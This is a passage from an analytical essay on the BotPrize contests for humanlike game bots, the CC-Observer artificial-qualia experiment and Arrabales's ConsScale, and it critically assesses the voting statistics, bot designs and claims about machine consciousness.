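| w00t | 4 of 43 | 9.30% | 4–22% |

CC-Bot2 led UT^2 by 4.5 percentage points. If judges were equally likely to take either bot for human, a gap at least this large would appear about two-thirds of the time. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 16 points in UT^2's favour to 25 points in CC-Bot2's. CC-Bot2 was the correct winner under the contest rules, but the votes do not establish that it was more humanlike than UT^2. They also do not clearly separate it from ICE-2010 or Discordia, and only its lead over w00t is hard to attribute to chance.

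Arrabales, by contrast, argued that the overall evaluation could be considered very significant because CC-Bot2 received 44 verdicts, compared with an average of 39 per bot. But 44 verdicts is still a small sample, and receiving more than the average doesn't make the evaluation precise.

The votes were not really independent either, because the same few people cast them. Seven of CC-Bot2's 14 "human" votes came from one judge, Ben Weber. Two other judges never took it for human, and the remaining four did so once or twice each. Weber also cast 12 of the 28 "human" votes for the other four bots. Still, about 64 percent of his verdicts were correct, which put him in the middle of the seven judges.

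Without Weber's votes, UT^2 would have won. Both bots would have kept seven "human" votes, but CC-Bot2 would have had more votes against it. A judge could give only one verdict on a player in each of the 12 matches, so Weber voted on CC-Bot2 between 7 and 12 times and on UT^2 between 2 and 12 times. Without him, CC-Bot2's rating would have been between 19 and 22 percent, and UT^2's between 23 and 33 percent. The order of the top two therefore depended on one judge, though this doesn't make UT^2 the better bot, because it is unfair to remove a winner's most favourable judge after the event.

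### The human players and the built-in bot

Arrabales and Muñoz emphasised how close CC-Bot2 had come to the human rated least humanlike, who scored about 35 percent. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *UT^2*, a paper on the runner-up, gives the complete ratings. The seven humans scored 80, 59, 48, 47, 42, 38 and 35 percent, an average of 50. CC-Bot2's closeness to the lowest-rated human is less impressive because that human was 15 points below the average, and CC-Bot2 was 18 points below.

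Five of the seven humans would also have failed the 50 percent test. On average, judges did no better than chance at recognising people, although they identified the competing bots correctly almost four times out of five. A bot could therefore have passed in this game by matching people whom the judges often mistook for bots, without being as convincing as a person normally is to other people.

Some of these mistakes happened because judges had at times posed as bots to harm their rivals, as several admitted after the contest. The scoring encouraged this, because a rival who fell for the trick died and lost ten points. Nobody recorded how often it happened, so there is no way to correct the human ratings for it. Posing as a bot would tend to lower those ratings and make the gap between people and bots look smaller than it was.

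The game's own bots were rated more humanlike than CC-Bot2. Schrum and colleagues reported a rating of 35.3982 percent for them, which corresponds to 40 "human" votes out of 113 and is less than a tenth of a percentage point below that of the lowest-rated human player. The built-in bots were not competing for the prize, so this did not affect the official result. In later slides, also titled *UT^2*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen concluded, "Native bots are better!"

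That claim is too strong statistically, because the interval for the game's built-in bots, 27 to 45 percent, overlaps heavily with CC-Bot2's. But the votes give no reason to think that CC-Bot2 was more humanlike than the built-in bots.

### What made the difference

Arrabales and Muñoz considered the separate step for selecting conscious content to be CC-Bot2's distinguishing feature. Arrabales later wrote that the bot had significantly demonstrated that consciousness-based systems can generate typically human behaviour. To test this claim, the team would need an ablation, a second version of the bot that lacks only the selection step. As with the exploring robot, that version could keep all the processors and follow a fixed order of priority.

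Neither the team's 2010 accounts of the winning bot nor Arrabales's own 2011 account includes such a test. The team's chapter in *Believable Bots*, edited by Hingston (2012), compares CERA-CRANIUM with Soar, ACT-R and Icarus, three general architectures that other researchers had used to control game characters. None of these comes from a theory of consciousness, but the chapter describes a Soar bot for a strategy game that used attention to filter out information unrelated to a particular place on the map, much as a context command does. It also reports that an Icarus bot searched for objects in a humanlike way. So architectures that aren't inspired by consciousness can also use attention and produce humanlike behaviour.

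The Texas team did test its bot with parts removed. UT^2 used recordings of people moving through the game to free itself when it got stuck, and by 2011 it also used them to explore. Schrum and colleagues compared versions that used the recordings for both purposes, for only one or for neither, with ten runs of each. The bot generally spent the least time stuck when it used them for both. The comparison isolates the effect of one component on time spent stuck, but not on whether judges think the bot is human.

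CC-Bot1 and CC-Bot2 both used the CERA-CRANIUM architecture, but CC-Bot1 failed to reach a final and CC-Bot2 won one. For CC-Bot2, the team changed the software platform and added 14 processors, several of which dealt with faults that had exposed earlier bots. One detected when the bot was stuck, another made it back away from a collision, and others controlled where it looked. The contest format and the competition had also changed, so comparing the two bots cannot show which change mattered. But the architecture alone was not enough, and the new processors are at least as plausible an explanation for the win as the consciousness model.

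The built-in bots did at least as well as CC-Bot2, although they had not been designed around a model of consciousness. This is evidence against the idea that a bot must select conscious content to be rated humanlike. Like CC-Bot2, the built-in bots never fired the judging gun. UT^2 did, and only 46 percent of its verdicts were correct. Its designers concluded that it is better for a bot not to judge than to judge badly. If judges noticed bad shots and became suspicious, CC-Bot2 may have gained some of its advantage by not using the gun.

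Schrum and colleagues listed reasons for their defeat, including problems with sniping and with following other players, glitches in firing, getting stuck a few times and perhaps seeming too skilled. They called these "mostly minutiae". They also found many of the judges' decisions hard to understand from the recordings, and suggested showing judges a video of each match and asking them what they had been thinking.

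An ablation study with human judges would have needed far more votes than the contest supplied. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two versions of CC-Bot2, such as 32 percent against 12, would require about 65 votes on each version. Detecting a difference as small as CC-Bot2's lead over UT^2 would require nearly 1,600 votes on each, or about 36 contests at 44 votes per contest.

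## The bots that later passed the contest's test

CC-Bot2 won the 2010 BotPrize without reaching the 50 percent rating needed to pass. Two bots without a global workspace reached it in 2012, finishing well ahead of NeuroBot, which had one. Comparing these three bots helps show whether humanlike play depends on a design inspired by consciousness.

### NeuroBot's workspace of simulated neurons

Zafeirios Fountas built NeuroBot for a master's degree at Imperial College London. One of his supervisors was David Gamez, whose four-part division of machine consciousness Arrabales had adopted. In *A Neuronal Global Workspace for Human-like Control of a Computer Game Character* (2011), Fountas, Gamez and Fidjeland wanted to connect two lines of research. Programs such as IDA and CERA-CRANIUM used a workspace to do demanding jobs but did not simulate neurons. Most of the neuroscientists' models did,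 but they had no body to control.

NeuroBot has about 20,000 spiking neurons, simulated cells that fire brief pulses as brain cells do. The firing rate of a group of 50 neurons represents a quantity such as the bot's health. A direction is represented by 108 neurons, each assigned to one angle around the bot, so an enemy on the left makes the neurons for "left" fire. The workspace has four linked layers that hold the same information and keep it active briefly, as a working memory.

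Shooting, for example, works as follows:

1. Sensory neurons put the direction of a nearby enemy into the workspace.
2. The shooting module reads it and produces a pattern of firing that represents how important it is to shoot.
3. This pattern competes for the workspace with patterns from other modules, such as those for fleeing and chasing.
4. If it wins, the workspace broadcasts it to all the connected modules, including the shooting module itself. The bot shoots if this makes the module's output neurons fire fast enough.

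The last step, which CERA-CRANIUM lacks, brings NeuroBot closer to Baars's theory.

The network used 108 neurons to represent a full circle, so neighbouring directions were more than three degrees apart, which is too coarse for hitting a target. It also treated the world as flat and could not choose a weapon. *Spiking Neural Networks for Human-like Avatar Control in a Simulated Environment* (Fountas, 2011) describes an optional "error correction system", written as ordinary code, that handled all three problems. Fountas acknowledges that the neural network no longer has full control of the character when the system is on.

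### NeuroBot's results

NeuroBot came second in the 2011 BotPrize with a rating of 35.7 percent, just behind a bot called ICE, which scored 37.5 percent. The Conscious-Robots team, which had won the year before, came third with 26.7 percent, and UT^2 came last with 21.4 percent. Fountas reports that NeuroBot led for most of the contest, until a poor internet connection slowed it down in the last two of the six rounds. The order of the top two means little, because their ratings could have come from as few as 3 votes out of 8 for ICE and 5 out of 14 for NeuroBot.

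The bots that come with the game scored 40 percent, again higher than every competitor. Four of the five human players scored between 50 and 67 percent, and the fifth scored only 20. CERA-CRANIUM won a different competition for humanlike bots that year, at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation.

The NeuroBot team also wanted a measure that did not rely on judges. In *A Neurally Controlled Computer Game Avatar With Humanlike Behavior* (2013), Gamez, Fountas and Fidjeland combined several statistics about a player's behaviour into one number. NeuroBot scored 33 percent and the most humanlike human scored 73 percent. The judges' figures had been 36 and 67 percent, so both methods put NeuroBot at roughly half the level of the most humanlike human.

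Fountas's thesis contains the kind of data such a measure uses. NeuroBot played 20 ten-minute rounds against three skilled people and one of the game's own bots. The table gives averages per round. The exploration score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest for a player who visits every part of the map without going back and forth.

| Measure | Three humans | NeuroBot | Built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
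| Exploration score | 0.49–0.62 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Health | 65–75 | 74 | 83 |
| Seconds spent shooting | 136–272 | 201 | 126 |
| Items collected | 43–55 | 53 | 173 |
| Speed | 12.0–17.7 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Jumps | 48–87 | 96 | 30 |
| Kills | 6–35 | 20 | 12 |

NeuroBot was closer than the built-in bot to the human range on five of the seven measures. The built-in bot was closer only on speed, and both were within the range for kills. Yet the contest judges rated the built-in bots slightly more humanlike than NeuroBot. There were too few votes to support a firm conclusion, but judges may notice different things from those the team counted. Few people would count the items an opponent collects, but a character moving at half the normal speed would be noticeable.

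### How UT^2 and MirrorBot worked

UT^2, the runner-up in 2010, later passed the test with a control system that used a fixed order of priority. It checks 11 modules in that order, and the first one whose trigger fires takes control. Getting unstuck comes first, followed by picking up useful items, and fighting comes before chasing or exploring.

Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, describe two sources for the bot's behaviour. Its fighting style came from neuroevolution, a method that creates many neural networks, tests them, and breeds new ones from the best with small random changes. Each network chose between movements such as advancing, retreating and dodging sideways. The best networks did the most damage to one of the game's own bots, took the least damage and rarely ran into walls.

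Evolution on these terms would tend to produce a bot with perfect aim, which would reveal that it wasn't human. The team so made its aim worse when it moved fast or the target was far away. They also made it imitate human grudges. Schrum said in the University of Texas at Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) that people will chase an enemy who has angered them even when it is against their interests.

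UT^2 moved around the map by replaying its recordings of human players. It stored them by location so that it could find a nearby recording and repeat the movements. If a replay went wrong, it tried another, and where it had no recording, it used a standard route-finding algorithm. The team removed stretches in which an opponent was present, because a person's reactions to that opponent would make no sense when replayed.

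By 2012 the bot also pretended to play the judging game. It was more likely to fire the judging gun at players it had spent time with, and it became more likely to fire as the match neared its end. If it saw a player make a correct judgement, it treated that player as human.

MirrorBot, by the Romanian doctoral student Mihai Polceanu, copied people in real time. *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, by Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, explains that it copied only opponents who seemed harmless. It ruled out anyone who fired a dangerous weapon at it, and its ideal target was a player who held fire or used the judging gun. MirrorBot recorded that player's aim, movement, jumps, crouches, shots and choice of weapon, and replayed them after a delay close to human visual reaction time. It reversed the directions so that it stayed face to face with the player at a constant distance.

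Mirroring suited the contest well, because a judge who came close to examine MirrorBot would see their own humanlike behaviour copied back. Jiménez, Mora and Fernández-Leiva note in *Evolutionary Interactive Bot for the FPS Unreal Tournament 2004* that the technique is useless against another bot.

Most of the time, however, MirrorBot followed default rules instead of mirroring anyone. Polceanu had tuned these rules at length to remove whatever looked botlike. For example, the bot headed for random spots near the map's navigation points rather than the points themselves, which made its path less regular. It also looked two points ahead, so that it seemed to anticipate corners. Separate modules for aiming, moving and shooting ran at the same time, with no workspace in which they had to compete.

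### The 2012 result

The 2012 contest used essentially the same judging method as the 2010 contest, with roughly equal numbers of humans and bots. The table shows the ratings for 2011 and 2012. A dash means the bot was not in that year's final results.

| Player | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorBot | – | 52.2% |
| UT^2 | 21.4% | 51.9% |
| ICE | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| NeuroBot | 35.7% | 26.1% |
| Conscious-Robots | 26.7% | – |
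| GladiatorBot | – | 21.7% |
| AMISBot | – | 16.0% |
| Human players (average) | 49% | 40% |

MirrorBot and UT^2 both passed the test and shared the $7,000 prize. NeuroBot fell to fourth place. Its creator blamed technical constraints that had forced him to remove a fifth of its neurons.

MirrorBot was judged 23 times and UT^2 27 times, so their ratings correspond to 12 and 14 "human" votes. Each bot would have failed if one of those votes had gone the other way. The votes alone cannot rule out a fluke, although Risto Miikkulainen, who led the UT^2 team, said the result was not one. The 95 percent intervals, calculated by the same method as for the 2010 results, are 33 to 71 percent for MirrorBot and 34 to 69 percent for UT^2. A bot that judges would call human only 40 percent of the time in the long run would still get at least 12 "human" votes out of 23 about one time in six.

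Results from other contests make luck a less likely explanation. UT^2 had already won a humanlike-bot competition at another conference that year, and MirrorBot was the top bot again in 2014 under different rules.

The University of Texas at Austin said that UT^2 had beaten half of the people, so judges found the other half at least as convincing as the bot. The human average of 40 percent led to headlines that went further, describing bots as more human than humans.

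### The 2014 edition and the end of the contest

After the 2012 contest, the organisers hoped to propose a new challenge for 2013, according to the announcement on Slashdot (2012), but no contest took place that year. The contest returned in 2014, when *Call for Competitors* (2014), on Arrabales's website Conscious Robots, invited new entries.

The main change was a second kind of judging. Players still judged one another during the match, but people recruited online also judged them from videos. The final score was the average of the two scores. A separate challenge tested how well the bots could judge others.

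None of the bots or the four humans reached 50 percent. The most humanlike person scored 49.7 percent, MirrorBot scored 46.7, and the other three people scored between 37 and 41. NizorBot came second among the bots with 41.2 percent. It had no workspace either. It used an expert player's rules, which its designers tuned by artificial evolution, pausing occasionally so that an expert could watch a video and preserve the features that looked human.

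Video viewers called players human about five times as often, on average, as fellow players did. The gap was largest for CCBot, apparently a descendant of CC-Bot2. Fellow players gave it the lowest score of all ten players, 6 percent, but viewers gave it 71 percent, more than they gave three of the four humans. Viewers cast few votes, and CCBot's 71 percent is consistent with 12 out of 17. Even so, a difference this large suggests that a humanness rating depends heavily on whether the judges play against the bot or watch it on video.

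Polceanu and colleagues concluded that contests should compare bots with the people in the same match rather than with an absolute threshold. On a low-gravity map in 2014, even people looked like bots because everyone spent most of the time gliding through the air.

The 2014 BotPrize seems to have been the last, although similar tests continued elsewhere. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues collected hundreds of online judgements of how people and AI agents navigate a video game. The judges could not reliably tell their agent from a person. This is a narrower achievement than passing the BotPrize, because it covers only navigation and the judges could not interact with the agent.

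### Humanness ratings as evidence of a bot's design

A high rating is evidence that a bot has a workspace only if bots with one tend to be rated higher than those without. The BotPrize results don't show this pattern. The best rating for a workspace bot under the in-game judging of 2010 to 2012 was NeuroBot's 36 percent, and the only two bots to pass had no workspace. UT^2's rating also went from 27 percent to 21 and then to 52 in three years, so improvements in particular skills, or a different set of judges, can matter at least as much as the overall architecture.

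The ratings are even weaker evidence of consciousness, because the contest tests only imitation, as Hingston (2009) explained in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*. MirrorBot, for example, imitates literally, by copying other players' actions. According to the Texas announcement, however, Turing argued that the best measure of machine sentience is whether a machine can fool people into believing it is human.

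MirrorBot's imitation also complicates the comparison, because when it copies a judge, the decisions about when to jump or turn come from the judge's brain, which on Baars's theory contains a workspace. The same is true of the human recordings in UT^2. *The bots are back in town…* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, attributes both wins to such replays and describes them as a weakness of Turing-style tests. This slightly overstates the role of replays, because UT^2's fighting style came from evolution and MirrorBot spent most of its time following its own rules. A good part of their humanlike play therefore did not depend on a workspace, either in the bot or in anyone it copied.

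These results don't show that a workspace is useless. NeuroBot was a student project and had poor aim, but in its first year it beat two teams that had been improving their bots for longer. The bots differed in their programmers, budgets and years of tuning as well as their designs. Only testing NeuroBot with and without its broadcast could separate the effect of the workspace from those other differences.

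The contest may also have been a poor place to look for the benefits of a workspace. Conscious Entities notes that much of the challenge was to avoid getting stuck or playing too well, and a programmer can deal with both in advance. A workspace should help most when something unforeseen happens and the agent has to draw on a specialist that nobody had linked to that situation. A better test would be to change the rules mid-match, for example by making health packs harmful, and see which bots adapted. NeuroBot and CC-Bot2 would probably have failed it, because neither could learn.

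## The visual experiment and the claim of artificial qualia

Arrabales also used CERA-CRANIUM to study what a machine's experience would contain, if it had any, which game play cannot settle. In 2010 he and his supervisors built CC-Observer, a cut-down version of the architecture that only processes images. They showed the same images to the program and to a person, and compared the program's output with what the person said she saw.

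### Synthetic phenomenology

Phenomenology is the study of experience as it appears to whoever has it. Calì (2022) reports in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology* that J. Scott Jordan introduced the term "synthetic phenomenology" at a workshop in Munich in 1998. Jordan used it to mean building conscious systems on artificial hardware, by analogy with synthetic biology.

In *Synthetic Phenomenology* (2009), Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex gave the term two more modest meanings. In the first, a researcher tries to characterise the phenomenal states that a robot has or models. In the second, the researcher uses a robot to specify phenomenal states, whether or not the robot has any.

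Language is poorly suited to describing what someone sees, which is the reason for using a robot. Chrisley and Parthemore (2007), in a paper also called *Synthetic Phenomenology*, proposed using pictures that either evoke an experience in the viewer or refer to it. They generated such pictures with a robot dog. As the dog turned its head, a program marked a map to show what the camera sensed in each direction and what the program predicted it would sense there.

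In *Towards the Generation of Visual Qualia in Artificial Cognitive Architectures*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis define synthetic phenomenology as simulating or modelling phenomenal states in artefacts. They think that specifying the contents of a machine's "experience" is useful even if the machine has none, because engineers can inspect a program's internal states far more easily than a living brain's.

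### Three stages of artificial qualia

Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2010), in *On the practical nature of artificial qualia*, divide the development of qualia in a machine into three stages. Their example is a robot watching a dot that appears to move.

1. **Perceptual content.** The robot combines readings of the outside world with readings of its own body, such as the direction of its cameras. Partial reconstructions of the scene compete until one consistent version remains. The content is "moving dot".
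2. **Introspection.** The robot monitors how it produces this content and represents its own reactions. If its designers made it track moving things or evaluate them positively, it would register that the dot had set off these responses. Arrabales and his colleagues describe the content as "what it is like to see a moving dot".
3. **Self-modulation and report.** The robot uses the representations from its introspection to adjust its own perception and behaviour, and to tell others that it is watching a moving dot.

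The weakest step is the one to introspection, where experience is supposed to enter. A record that a dot triggered the tracker and received a positive score plainly represents the robot's reactions. But calling this record "what it is like" assumes that experience consists in representing one's own perception in this way, which is the point in dispute.

Arrabales's working hypothesis is that qualia are the only contents of subjective experience and that they have a clear function. According to Arrabales and colleagues, a creature has qualia when it can introspect some of its perceptual processes and use the result to regulate the whole system. On this account, the redness someone experiences when looking at a red object is their perceptual system's reaction to the colour.

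They leave open whether any experience accompanies the corresponding process in a machine. They also warn that finding the proposed mechanisms in a machine would not prove that it has qualia, because the definition is a hypothesis. They suggest that researchers could test the function of qualia by comparing conscious and unconscious machines on complex tasks, though nobody can yet do this. But the researchers would first need an independent way to tell which machines were conscious. If they used the three stages to sort the machines, better performance by the introspective ones would show only that introspection is useful.

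The experiment used a looser definition, which defines artificial qualia as the contents under the "spotlight" in a program inspired by global workspace theory and does not require introspection. Arrabales and colleagues say that CC-Observer covers the perceptual stage and, to some extent, the stage of self-modulation and report. But they also say that this last stage depends on representations from introspection, which they had not implemented. CC-Observer therefore has artificial qualia on the looser definition but not on the stricter one.

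### The CC-Observer experiment

The team disabled the motors of a simulated Pioneer robot and gave it a single sensor, a simulated forward-facing camera with 320 by 200 pixels and a 72-degree field of view. CC-Observer had one workspace, in the physical layer, and no working mission layer. Each simple percept combined an image with the camera's position and direction. One specialised processor found white regions and another detected movement from changes in the pixels. The core layer had only one goal, to attend to whatever stood out, so it sent context commands pointing to white regions or movement.

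This version of the model sends the winning percept itself back to all available processors, a broadcast that the general architecture lacks. The experiment used only two processors, so it could show little about what a broadcast is useful for.

The program could not describe its percepts in words, so the researchers used a display called the CERA Viewer. The display drew red pixels where the program had located a white object and a black mark showing the direction of any movement. The human subject, H, had no previous knowledge of the field. The researchers asked her to watch the white objects on a computer screen and say what they were doing.

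The experiment used three stimuli: a still white object, a white object moving in a straight line, and a pair of white dots flashing in turn. The flashing sequence showed a dot on the left for 100 milliseconds, a black screen for 50, a dot on the right for 100 and another black screen for 50, then repeated. At suitable speeds, people see such dots as one dot moving back and forth, an illusion called apparent motion.

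The workspace kept percepts for up to 500 milliseconds, longer than a full cycle of the flashing dots, so the motion detector could compare each dot with the one before it. When the workspace kept percepts for less time than the black gap lasted, the movement marks disappeared.

| Stimulus | H's report | Viewer's display | Missing from the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still object | A white object resting on the ground near the centre of the screen | The object's location | The ground |
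| Moving object | A round object moving uniformly | Its location and direction | The uniform speed |
| Two flashing dots | A ball continuously moving from side to side | Marks for movement to the left and right | Continuous movement through the black gaps |

The display partly matched H's first two reports. It lacked the ground and the speed because neither processor could detect them. In the paper's text, H reports that the moving object went from right to left, but in the illustration she reports left to right. This may be a slip, but the viewer could display only location and direction, so uncertainty about the direction leaves half of the claimed match uncertain.

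Arrabales and colleagues acknowledged that the third display did not correspond to H's smooth visual experience and concluded that the program needed improvement. They planned to add percepts based on expectations and then try other illusions. They also suggested that illusions might be a by-product of a perceptual system that copes well with noisy images. If so, a robot with very good vision might be subject to them too.

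### Whether the third result was a mismatch

The viewer displayed no movement during the black gaps, but this does not prove that the program failed to represent continuous movement. *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (Dennett, 1992) discusses a version of the illusion with two spots of different colours, in which people see one spot move and abruptly change colour about halfway. They cannot have worked out the new colour before the second spot appeared, but Dennett argues that the brain need not then insert the missing frames to represent the movement.

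Dennett argues that the brain does not need such frames. Once it has registered the second spot, it can conclude that one spot moved and changed colour on the way. He compares this to a sentence about the moon going round the earth, which represents continuous motion without being a continuous series of pictures. Similarly, a percept that CC-Observer created after the second flash could represent movement through the gap, even though the viewer had displayed nothing at the time. Dennett and Kinsbourne explain that, on the multiple drafts model, the timing of events in the brain does not determine the order in which things seem to happen.

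Still, the movement marks give only a direction. They don't show whether the program treated the two dots as one object or represented it as passing through the middle. The psychologist Paul Kolers had a better way to find out what his subjects had seen. He asked them to show with a pointer where along the path the spot had changed colour. Arrabales could have added a processor that needed the object's position halfway across the gap. If the workspace could supply that position, it would contain information about a continuous path, regardless of what the viewer drew.

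Some scientists think the brain does fill in missing information. In *Finding out about filling-in*, Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998) cite evidence that neural activity spreads across regions when people perceive brightness, and they reject Dennett's view that perceptual completion is always a matter of "finding out". But they also reject what they call analytic isomorphism, the requirement that some stage in the brain have the same structure as the experience. So neither side would demand a picture of the ball in every gap.

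Expectations may not fully solve the problem either. After a few cycles, a program could predict the next dot and draw a ball on its way there, but people see the coloured spot move and change colour on the first trial, before they can learn what comes next. To reproduce this, a program would have to reinterpret the first dot after the second appeared. CC-Observer had a long enough memory for that but no processor to do it.

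### What a match would have shown

A programmer could have made the third display match H's report by drawing a ball at intermediate positions. Some televisions add intermediate images in a similar way to make films look smoother, and nobody concludes that the televisions experience movement. Such a match would be evidence only that the program drew the ball successfully.

The choice of judge is also a problem. Arrabales and colleagues propose that a human observer can decide whether the display matches her own visual experience. But she can only compare her own experience of the original images with her own experience of the display. The raw camera feed would do extremely well on this test, because two flashing dots on the viewer would give her the same illusion as two flashing dots on the original screen. A program that did no visual processing could therefore beat CC-Observer. Chrisley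 and Parthemore hold, as Calì explains their position, that having an image of something is not enough for experiencing it.

The human standard is also less certain than it looks. Hoerl argues in *Seeing Motion and Apparent Motion* that the philosophical debate rests on a mistaken view of what apparent motion is like for people. H's words are good evidence that she had an impression of movement, but one untrained person's phrase is not enough to decide between rival accounts of that impression.

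A more demanding experiment would test for similarities that nobody had programmed in. People see apparent motion only at certain rates, so researchers could vary the time between the dots and compare the longest gap at which people still see motion with the longest at which the program still marks it. CC-Observer has a 500-millisecond memory, so it would probably keep marking movement across gaps of several hundred milliseconds. The researchers could adjust the memory until the two limits agreed, then check whether the same setting predicted people's responses to a different illusion. Success would be evidence that the program modelled part of human visual processing, but it would not settle whether the program felt anything.

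### Whether "quale" is the right word

A functionalist can accept that some of a machine's internal states might be qualia. In *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) propose that qualia are properties of the "virtual machine" states that cause people to think and talk about qualia. A virtual machine here is a system described at the level of its software, as when someone says a computer is running a web browser.

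On their account, some systems can attend to intermediate steps in their own perception. For example, someone who gently wiggles her lower eyelid while looking at a tree can notice that the tree looks different and attribute the change to her eye. Such states may seem private and impossible to describe. A theory should explain why they seem that way, but they need not actually be private or indescribable.

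This defends the three-stage model much better than it defends CC-Observer. None of CC-Observer's percepts caused it to think or talk about its experience. The researchers wrote the viewer, chose its symbols and called the contents qualia, so all the talk of qualia in the experiment came from them.

A phenomenal realist, who thinks that felt qualities are real and cannot be reduced to functions, would object that Arrabales is describing something other than qualia. Realists have traditionally considered qualia private and intrinsic, meaning that a quale is what it is regardless of its relations to anything else, and these features made qualia seem hard to explain. An entry in CC-Observer's workspace has neither feature, because anyone with the viewer can inspect it and it affects the program only through its relations to other entries and processors.

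Chrisley and Sloman reply to this type of objection that "qualia" may refer to whatever states cause people to use the word, even if those states are neither private nor intrinsic. They compare this to people in the ancient world, who were talking about gold even though they had false beliefs about it. To use this reply, Arrabales would have to show that selected workspace contents cause people's talk of qualia and that CC-Observer's percepts are relevantly similar, but the experiment tested neither claim.

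The realist can support this point with the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment in which two people's visual systems function identically but things that look red to one look green to the other. If this is possible, a complete account of a machine's functions, including all three of Arrabales's stages, would still leave out how things look to it. The functionalist philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that it is impossible, because if a strawberry looked different to the two people, they would have different beliefs about its colour and so would not function identically. Critics think this assumes what he needs to prove. An experiment like Arrabales's cannot settle the argument. *Applied ethics* (2025), a more recent article on synthetic phenomenology, notes that there is still no widely accepted theory of consciousness.

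For CC-Observer, "selected percept" would be a better name than "artificial quale", because it describes everything the program did without suggesting that the program had an experience. For a functionalist, the word "quale" would become more useful if a machine could represent how something looked as well as how it was. Apparent motion would be a good test, because H could learn that the dots were stationary and still see a moving ball, while CC-Observer had no way to record that a movement was only apparent. A robot that could record this, and use it to stop chasing a ball that wasn't there, would have a functional counterpart to the difference between appearance and reality. The realist would still ask whether the robot had a visual experience of the ball.

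## The levels and cognitive skills of ConsScale

ConsScale grades how an agent is built and what it can do, which avoids the dispute over qualia. Arrabales intended the scale for any artificial agent, including programs without a physical body. A web program can have a simulated body, and sending a message counts as an action.

The table shows the 2011 version of the scale. Each row gives the component an agent needs beyond those of the lower levels, and one or two typical skills. The last column gives Arrabales's comparison with living things and, from level 3, with the age of a child.

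| Level | Component added | Typical skills | Living analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 Disembodied | None; no clear boundary with its surroundings | None | Amino acid in a protein |
| 0 Isolated | Body | None | Isolated chromosome |
| 1 Decontrolled | Sensors and actuators, with no working link | None | Dead bacterium |
| 2 Reactive | Fixed link from sensing to action | Reflexes | Virus |
| 3 Adaptive | Memory, and sensors for its own body | Learning new reflexes; selecting relevant input | Earthworm; 1 month |
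| 4 Attentional | Attention mechanism | Learning by trial and error; chasing or fleeing a target | Fish; 5 months |
| 5 Executive | Memory for several tasks at once | Switching between tasks; pursuing several goals | Four-legged mammal; 9 months |
| 6 Emotional | Assessment of its own state | Mapping its own body; generalising lessons | Monkey; 1 year |
| 7 Self-conscious | Model of itself | Recognising itself; learning to use tools | Monkey; 18 months |
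| 8 Empathic | Models of others as selves | Learning by imitation; making tools | Chimpanzee; 2 years |
| 9 Social | Accurate communication of its internal state | Lying; developing a culture in groups | Human; 4 years |
| 10 Human-like | Accurate verbal communication of its internal state | Passing the Turing test | Human; adult |
| 11 Super-conscious | Coordination of several streams of consciousness | Managing several streams at once | None known |

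The first three levels are reference points and include no skills. An agent at these levels cannot do anything yet because it lacks a boundary between itself and its surroundings, a way to sense and act, or a working link between sensing and acting.

Arrabales called these "levels of consciousness", but in Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*, an agent first counts as conscious to some extent at level 6 and as self-conscious at level 7. Even on Arrabales's own terms, then, a rating below level 6, such as CC-Bot2's level 2, does not mean that a bot is slightly conscious.

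Arrabales illustrated level 6 with a robot that lifts loads and has learned to fear those over 500 kilograms. At level 5, the robot would apply a lesson like this only to the task where it learned it. At level 6, it would conclude that it cannot handle such loads in general and would avoid new tasks that involved them. An agent at level 11 could hold several conscious conversations at once and use what it learned from one in the others.

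### Two kinds of criterion

Each level has an architectural criterion and a behavioural one. The architectural criterion is a list of components, which Arrabales defined by their function. A memory spread across a whole neural network therefore counts as much as one stored in a single module. The behavioural criterion is a list of cognitive skills, numbered by level and item. For example, CS7,4 is self-recognition, the fourth skill at level 7.

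In *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009) explained why they wanted to assess both a machine's behaviour and its inner workings. A programmer can write behaviour that looks conscious into a machine in advance, so a measure that relied on behaviour alone would be easy to fool. Inspecting the inner workings as well should prevent this.

But checking for components is not enough to catch a scripted agent. A game bot could have a memory and an attention mechanism and still flee from danger only because a programmer wrote that rule. An inspector would have to trace how the bot produces the behaviour. The list of components is also not entirely consistent, since the 2011 text describes a mechanism for self-assessment at level 5 but the accompanying architecture adds it at level 6.

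An agent holds a level only if it meets every requirement of that level and of all the lower ones. In the Estoril paper, Arrabales and colleagues used the mirror test as the reference test for level 7. An animal or robot passes this test if it recognises its own reflection, but they noted that passing would not be enough to reach level 7. A robot that recognised itself in a mirror but could not learn would remain at level 2.

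Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions* uses Adaptive-Bot, a bot that ran on CERA-CRANIUM in Unreal Tournament 2004, as a worked example. On the 2009 list of skills, it had reflexes, both level 3 skills, six of the ten level 4 skills, and two of the five level 5 skills, including reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). It still rated level 3 because it lacked the other four level 4 skills.

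The level therefore depends only on the first gap in an agent's abilities, not on any skills above it. One level 3 agent might lack only one level 4 skill, while another might have no higher skills. Arrabales showed such differences with a numerical score and a chart of the agent's results at each level.

### Where the order comes from

In the Nokia paper, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had picked one path through a virtually infinite range of possible agents. They replied that human evolution is the most advanced known example of how a conscious agent develops, so they had tried to select the most significant stages in the evolution of animals and the development of children.

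They also argued that doing generally comes before understanding, just as people learn to speak before they learn grammar. The scale therefore places adapting to and exploring the surroundings below imagination. In their view, an agent that could imagine but not adapt or explore would not be a useful step towards a conscious one.

By 2011 Arrabales had organised the skills into four sequences:

- **Perception and action:** perceiving, adapting, attending, switching between tasks, planning and imagining.
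- **Emotion:** having an emotion, having a feeling (a representation of the emotion's effects on the body), being conscious of the feeling, and simulating emotions.
- **Learning:** learning by trial and error, from rewards, by forming general lessons, by using tools, and from social life.
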